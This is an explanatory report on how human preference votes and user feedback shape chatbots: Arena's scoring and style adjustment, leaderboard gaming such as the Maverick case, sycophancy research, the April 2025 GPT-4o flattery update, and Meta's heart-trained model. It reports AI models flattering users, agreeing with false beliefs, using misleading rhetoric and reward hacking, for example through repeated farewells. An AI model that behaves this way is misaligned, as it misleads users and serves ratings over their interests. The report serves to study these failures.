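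When the advice people ask for is wrong, the error often shows only later. Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with chatbots trained on simulated customers' picks. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the purchase met the requirement they had been given, and then rated the chatbot again.

| Training feedback came | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Real outcome (−1 to 1) | Regretted the purchase |
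|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. For that chatbot, first ratings had no significant correlation with how well people actually did. Participants rated one chatbot at a time and didn't spend their own money, but they would also have made a side-by-side pick before knowing the outcome. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on a shopping benchmark.

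Users will probably never discover other kinds of error, such as a wrong date or an invented reason for a historical event. In another of Surge AI's examples, two answers disagreed about when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the wrong one won. Asking for feedback a month later wouldn't help, because a user who believed the wrong answer would still be satisfied. Chatbot Arena's graduate students needed several minutes for each comparison because they looked such things up.

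## Which surface features win picks?

On Arena, longer answers tend to win. So do answers with more citations, even when the cited pages are unrelated to the claims. Headings, lists and bold type help much less once the analysis accounts for length. These are correlations in votes on real requests, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for fuller advice.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

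Arena is the largest public record of ordinary people choosing between two answers. In 2026 it reported over 82 million votes from more than 10 million monthly users. The site reveals the two models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings, so a well-known brand shouldn't win votes by its name alone.

Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. The scores use the chess rating scale, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes that pick a side between them. Arena filters out votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily and conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity.

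Some newer votes come from people who hadn't set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turns 10% of one-to-one chats into comparisons. Since May, those votes have counted toward the leaderboard. The requests in these chats are longer and harder, and the votes resemble the picks that ChatGPT collects by interrupting its users.

### Taking style out of the score

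Users can still see how a model writes when its name is hidden. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an adjustment for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

For each vote, the software calculates how much the two answers differ on each feature. For length, the difference is

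z = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the four differences so that their effects are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(left answer wins) = σ(left model's score − right model's score + the sum of γ × z over the four features)

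where σ(x) again stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and each feature has its own γ, the size of its effect.

The regression estimates the models' scores and the four effects together. It can separate them because the same model writes long answers to some requests and short ones to others. If models win more often when their answer is the longer one, the regression attributes part of their success to length. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features.

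| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming the regression measures length and lists in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51% of the time. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, presumably because longer answers contain more of them.

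These effects were large enough to change the ranking.

| Model | Rank on all requests | Rank on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically, so a small change in score can move a model several places. Formatting can also matter more for one model than it does on average. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it to 10th.

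By October 2026 the adjusted ranking was the default view for text, according to a tracking page also titled *Chatbot Arena*. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features because recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted scores for answers that use web search, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

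LMSYS acknowledges that the adjustment can't separate length from useful content. Suppose one chatbot adds a paragraph to its tomato advice on telling overwatering from a fungus, and another adds an equally long paragraph praising the garden. The regression makes the same correction for both. Its estimate for length combines the appeal of length itself with the value of whatever longer answers usually contain. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena notes a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

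The adjustment also changes only the ranking, not the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on Arena's published votes will still teach it to favour length unless they correct for that separately.

### Citations that don't support the claims

Answers that draw on web search also show citations, which readers can check. *Search Arena* collected 12,652 votes on such answers over seven weeks in the spring of 2025 and used the same kind of regression to measure the effects of various features. The effect was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. An answer one unit ahead on citations would therefore win about 55% of votes against one from an equally strong model.

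The researchers examined about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, to find out whether the citations had to be relevant to win picks. They retrieved the cited pages and used a language model to split the answers into claims and classify each page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

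That is strong evidence that voters reward the appearance of research, because an irrelevant citation gives no reason to believe the claim next to it. But the claim may still be true and useful, and an answer with more cited claims usually makes more claims, so extra content could account for some of the 0.27. Users could also miss some of the irrelevant citations even after opening the link, because the page was loosely related or the claim went only slightly further than its source.

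Voters also seemed to care where the citations led. Links to programming sites, blogs and social media had small positive effects, and links to Wikipedia had a small negative one (−0.071). Voters may have had good reasons to prefer answers without Wikipedia links. The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about the news.

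In a separate test, the researchers compared a Gemini model with and without web search on Arena's general site, turning off the search version's citations so that they couldn't influence voters. Of 544 votes, 143 went to the version with search, 156 went to the version without it, and 245 were ties. On simple factual questions, however, the version with search won significantly more often, so voters could apparently recognize some of the benefit of searching even without seeing citations.

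### Position, opening lines and speed

Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left in the comparisons it inserted into ordinary chats. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because the new answer fitted the conversation better. Arena now corrects its rankings for both effects, but its changelog doesn't give the size of either.

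Search Arena placed the two answers on the left and right at random, so that no model benefited from its position. People may still have picked some answers for being on the left, which would add noise to the votes. A company that always put its new version on the left couldn't tell whether users preferred the version or the position.

Search Arena also varied how the citations looked, using either each company's own style or a standard one, and found no significant effect on votes. Because the software controlled the format, this result is better evidence than a correlation. It suggests that the number of citations matters more than their design.

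Arena's style features don't include an answer's opening line or how quickly it appeared, so either could still affect the adjusted scores. Both could plausibly influence votes, because people can vote without reading to the end. Slow answers can still win. The two highest-rated models in Search Arena were reasoning models, which usually take longer to reply. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to show people the same answers with different delays.

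### Llama 4 Maverick

A company can tune a model for the features that win votes on Arena. In April 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model was a version of Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta had advertised the model's Arena score of 1417 and described the model as an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

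LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

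Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and it updated its policies.

The episode suggests that tuning a model for conversation can move it a long way up the ranking. It doesn't show how much emoticons and formatting contributed, because the tuning may also have changed the answers' content.

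### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Meta had tested many other versions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked unnamed models on Arena between January and March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate image leaderboard, and 10 from Google. A company could see all its versions' scores privately and publish only the score of the version it chose to release.

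Testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best in users' votes is best-of-N sampling, with whole models as the candidates and the votes as the reward. The winning version may have been lucky, or voters may prefer it.

To measure luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores were consistent because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company still benefits if it can publish the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points. The top score among 27 identical models would average about 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That would imply that the top-scoring model wins 53% of votes against a copy of itself.

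The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

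New votes can correct for luck, but not for a real difference in popularity. Suppose the 27 versions' true popularity has a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular version is then about 40 points above average, and it will keep that lead however many people vote. If the versions differ mainly in how chatty they are, the company will have selected for chattiness.

Companies can also learn from Arena's conversations. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly lower with Arena data (64.4% and 65.9%) than without it (66.5%). Arena objected that no humans had voted in this test, so it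 doesn't show how far the models would have risen in the real ranking. The test does suggest that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of request without knowing more.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test several versions. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and lets any company test as many versions as Arena has room for.

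Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every version's score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Arena also gives them conversation data to help improve their models. If a company releases a version it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies that offer a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. This rule would cover a case like Maverick's.

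Votes now also affect which model people get on Arena itself. In 2026, Arena made Max the default in one-to-one chats. Max chooses a model for each request, and Arena says more than 5 million votes power it.

### Whether a popular feature is a distortion

Arena defends selecting models by vote. It says that helping companies find their best models "is a good thing", and LMArena called it positive when testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". If a numbered list is easier to follow while gardening, a model that learns to write numbered lists has improved. A feature that wins votes is a distortion only if it also wins when the content is equally good, or wins despite worse content.

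Some evidence suggests that voters prefer longer answers for the content they add. In Search Arena, the effect of length on simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Voters apparently cared less about length when there was less to say, although they still leaned towards the longer answer when a single fact would have been enough. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people slightly disliked superficial features, which is also evidence against a general taste for padding.

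Irrelevant citations are harder to defend because they seem only to make an answer look better supported. But the Search Arena study did not compare the same answer with and without them.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Formatting would be easier to test than length, because researchers can show people the same words with and without headings, whereas adding words without adding content produces padding. People could dislike padding in a trial and still vote for longer answers on Arena, where they have to judge quickly whether the extra paragraphs say anything useful.

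## Do people pick the answer that agrees with them?

When people tried three chatbots and chose one to keep talking to, just over half chose the one built to agree with them. Paid raters comparing two answers also slightly favour the one that matches the user's views, though they usually prefer a well-explained correction to a convincing falsehood.

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on who is asking, unlike its length or headings. The same answer about tomatoes can match one gardener's view and contradict another's. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

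### What paid raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from a public human preference dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

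Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people picked, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, which is roughly the effect of an extra standard deviation of length on Arena. People also picked truthful answers more often.

Raters could produce this pattern without liking flattery, because users are often right. Suppose gardeners who suggest a diagnosis are right 80% of the time, and every rater picks the correct answer. When one answer agrees with the gardener and the other doesn't, the agreeing one wins 80% of the time. A reward model that can't judge the diagnosis would learn to score agreeing answers higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. A chatbot trained heavily on that reward would then also agree with the 20% of gardeners who are wrong. Sharma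 and colleagues included truthfulness in their regression to separate it from agreement. But wherever GPT-4 missed a difference in accuracy, the regression's estimate for agreement could still include the effect of that difference.

Another experiment tested false beliefs directly, using 266 common misconceptions. Five people without internet access judged each pair of replies to a user who had stated one of them. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

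The reward model behind Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, the agreeing reply scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. These agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each misconception.

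Of the human-judgement studies discussed here, this one comes closest to a side-by-side pick, because raters saw both answers together. It tests whether people can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for a falsehood. Because the raters were judging replies to somebody else, it does not test whether people like being told they are right.

### When people judge answers to their own questions

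Shapira and colleagues expect models to become more sycophantic when the same person writes the request and judges the answers. A rater judging answers to someone else's request may favour a supportive reply out of sympathy for the user, without sharing the user's belief. People judging answers to their own questions have a further reason to favour agreement, since the agreeing answer matches what they already think. The researchers didn't test this prediction, but people on ChatGPT and Arena normally judge answers to their own requests. If the prediction is right, studies of paid raters understate how much users' picks favour agreement.

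In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed their own concerns in short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. One chatbot agreed with the person's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned those views and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. Participants then picked the chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the one that agreed with them.

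The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got about 25% and 20% of the choices. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing chatbot would win about 70% of the time against either of them alone, a stronger preference than the 60% assumed for confident answers in the tomato example. But people were choosing between whole conversations, and their preference might be weaker or stronger with two answers on one screen.

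People who picked the agreeing chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore seem to have noticed a trade-off and chosen feeling understood over objective advice.

Most other experiments have people rate one chatbot without seeing an alternative. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing 11 models with people. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had decided that a poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

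The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with an endorsing or disapproving model. The table shows how much endorsement changed their answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

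| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% after an endorsing reply. A warmer or more machine-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised their opinion of it, but endorsement influenced them just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI.

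Participants often called the endorsing model "objective", "fair" or "honest". They had no second reply to compare, so they may not have noticed that the model left out the other person's side. Showing two answers side by side could help people notice the omission, if the answers disagree.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply, partly because people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim's study included a neutral chatbot, and most people still chose the agreeing one. Dislike of criticism probably plays some part too, since Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a University of Michigan report, says that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues.

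### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

An experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) measured what people enjoyed and what they felt they had learned. According to Lee's Korean blog post about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default settings.

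People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Lee points out that each person had only one conversation, on one kind of problem, and that feeling you have learned something is different from making a better decision. Longer replies are also hard to interpret, since people may write more just to defend themselves against an objection.

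In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Participants discussed personal topics every other day with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for a control group that had no chatbot. Users of the agreeing chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, they showed no significant gain in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. They spent about as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a comparison the researchers had planned as exploratory. The researchers also found no significant increase in how far users rated themselves above the average person, an effect that PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots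 inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports from other experiments.

The steady ratings are awkward for a company. In Liang's shopping experiment, people thought less of the misleading chatbot once they learned whether their purchase was suitable, but users of Ibrahim's agreeing chatbot did not become disappointed over three weeks. People eventually find out that they bought the wrong television, but they may never learn that an apology to a friend would have worked if they never make one.

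Agreement isn't bad in itself. In another of Ibrahim's studies, people rated the agreeing chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, and about the same for practical advice. Someone who wants comfort after a funeral has good reason to pick the warmer answer. Agreement is also often correct. For example, a person who has decided to leave an abusive partner may need to hear that the decision is sound.

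Users also differ in what they like. About 45% of Ibrahim's participants preferred one of the other two chatbots. In 2025, an informal website let people choose blind between answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and among the visitors who posted their results, some preferred GPT-5 and others preferred GPT-4o. A pick doesn't show whether the user wanted comfort, recognized good advice or just enjoyed being told they were right. A reward model trained on many such picks will learn some mixture of the three, and a chatbot that can tell users apart could flatter only the users who reward it for doing so.

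### How optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Their test with 128 replies per question compared average scores, but averages don't settle the matter, because training favours the highest-scoring answers most. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, where a smaller β means harder optimization, agreement increases exactly when

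average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

This is almost the same as comparing average scores when β is large, but when β is small, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others.

Suppose a gardener insists that an overwatered tomato plant needs more water, and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and score 0, while 10% are very charming and score 2. The agreeing answers therefore average 0.2, well below the corrections.

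| β | Answers that agree at the optimum | Penalty needed to stay at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | none |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 1.04 |

Light optimization makes the chatbot slightly more honest, but harder optimization on the same reward makes it agree with the user almost every time. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested only a lightly trained version, would expect harder optimization to make it more honest.

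The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the gardener before optimization. If it agreed only once in 1,000 answers, optimization at β = 0.5 would raise that to just over twice in 1,000. At β = 0.2, the rate would still reach 15%.

Whether a reward model learns to favour agreement depends on the average log-odds of people's picks, so it can favour correction even if people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log-odds are then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few errors that nearly everyone rejects can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement in most other pairs.

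The last column of the table shows the correction that Shapira and colleagues propose. On questions where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = β × ln(average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising above its original level. Calculating a penalty for every question would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all questions with a false belief.

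They haven't trained a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The correction is hard to apply because users often only hint at their beliefs, and a model can agree by leaving things out. Software that detects agreement will therefore make mistakes that training can exploit. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the tomato chatbot to contradict gardeners who are right.

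### How much of it comes from preferences

The penalty also doesn't reduce the original 20%, and in real models the starting level may account for most of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users too readily when giving advice.

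Before preference training, developers trained these models on example answers to teach them to follow requests. After this step, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was 7.2 points, in how often one model echoed users' opinions.

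Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families. They found that before developers turned the models into assistants, they rarely dropped a stated answer in response to an objection, but every version did so afterwards. Yang's raw models, however, often gave up correct answers. Raw models produce many malformed replies, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Yao's result suggests that the change happens during the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, but those stages include training on example answers as well as on preferences.

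Neither study rules out a role for people's preferences. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the training data activated a pattern inside each model associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated it more than the rejected ones. Many of the example answers also came from leading commercial models that had gone through preference training. A preference for agreement could therefore have reached the small models indirectly, through answers that looked like ordinary examples. The researchers couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how they trained those models.

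The amount and type of preference training also matter. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes. Reinforcement learning made the model repeat users' mistakes more, and made its feedback on arguments depend more on whether the user liked them. Yang's models are also much smaller than commercial ones, and their developers used different preference data. A modest effect in those models doesn't rule out a large one in a product trained to give users' reactions more weight, as GPT-4o was in the update that made it flattering.

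## What happened when companies trained or released models on user feedback?

When companies trained models on user feedback, they usually got more of what they measured, whether that was hearts, long conversations or AI-written code that programmers kept. Some models also got worse in ways the measure didn't capture. They flattered users, said goodbye for no reason or avoided difficult work.

None of the four companies in the table has said it trained these models on users' picks between side-by-side answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how such picks shape a model.

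| Product | What users did | Use in training | Tests with users or before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Gave thumbs up or down | One of several rewards | A/B tests of thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Gave hearts to answers | One of three rewards | A/B test of how often users gave hearts |
| Chai, 2023 | Kept chatting, regenerated replies, gave stars | Trained a reward model that chose among candidates | A/B tests of conversation length and return visits |
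| Cursor Tab | Accepted or rejected suggested edits | The reward itself | New versions went to users several times a day |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Reacted to the model's work on their code | Source of the reward | Automated tests before each release, plus A/B tests |

### The GPT-4o update

In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small training changes that the company had first tested separately.

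In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the April 2025 update for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the model and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

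OpenAI also has a team, Model Behavior, that tries out new versions by hand. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because OpenAI's decision was worse if it knew about the flattery than if it had only a vague warning.

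According to both accounts, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good test scores and happy users, and it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

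#### What OpenAI blamed

OpenAI believes that the update's new reward for thumbs ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

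Changes that each look harmless can cause trouble together, so testing them separately can miss the problem. In an invented example, a chatbot agrees 20% of the time before training with the gardener who insists that an overwatered tomato plant needs more water. The reward for correcting the gardener is 1 point higher than the reward for agreeing, and each of three changes raises the reward for agreeing by 0.4 points. After training at β = 0.1, the chatbot would agree 0.06% of the time with any one of the changes, 3% with any two, and 65% with all three.

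The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because training had pushed the model towards answers that users liked and the test then checked whether users liked them. Most users may never have disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the A/B testers liked it and that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and the two groups may have had different tastes.

It is still unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the shift. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified it, and neither of the company's statements describes training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.

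#### After the rollback

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer.

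In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. That month, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, though it did watch whether they returned. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore still under pressure to please users after the update. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

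### Hearts at Meta

Meta AI users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers collected a million answers, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that a reward model had enough positive examples to learn from. The model used up to ten turns of conversation to estimate how likely the latest answer was to get a heart.

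The scoring model was good at predicting what users would do. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave heart reactions in Meta's A/B tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each update used the highest-scoring of four candidate answers. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators. The heart reward was weighted 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. Each version then answered at least a million real requests.

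| Result | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent when one person may have sent many of them.

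Meta's researchers describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions implies that annotators would prefer the last version's answer to the first's about 44% of the time, compared with about 48% for the middle version's answer. Both percentages are rough because they come from applying the formula to average scores. In the paper's summary, the researchers write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That description is fair for the middle version but generous for the last, which achieved the 28% rise.

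Training on hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Heart rates rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers broke down the results by type of conversation, not type of user, so the results don't show whether lonely people, for example, responded differently.

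The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is reward hacking, because farewells raised the score whether or not the user wanted to leave.

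#### The same problems in Meta's AI characters

Other Meta researchers had similar trouble with the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that they trained to increase engagement. They built reward models to predict thumbs, hearts and whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but judged these reward models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

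Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common. They also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the reward model favoured wordy answers over useful questions. The balance of praise and complaints also differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings from the activity alone, regardless of the answer's quality.

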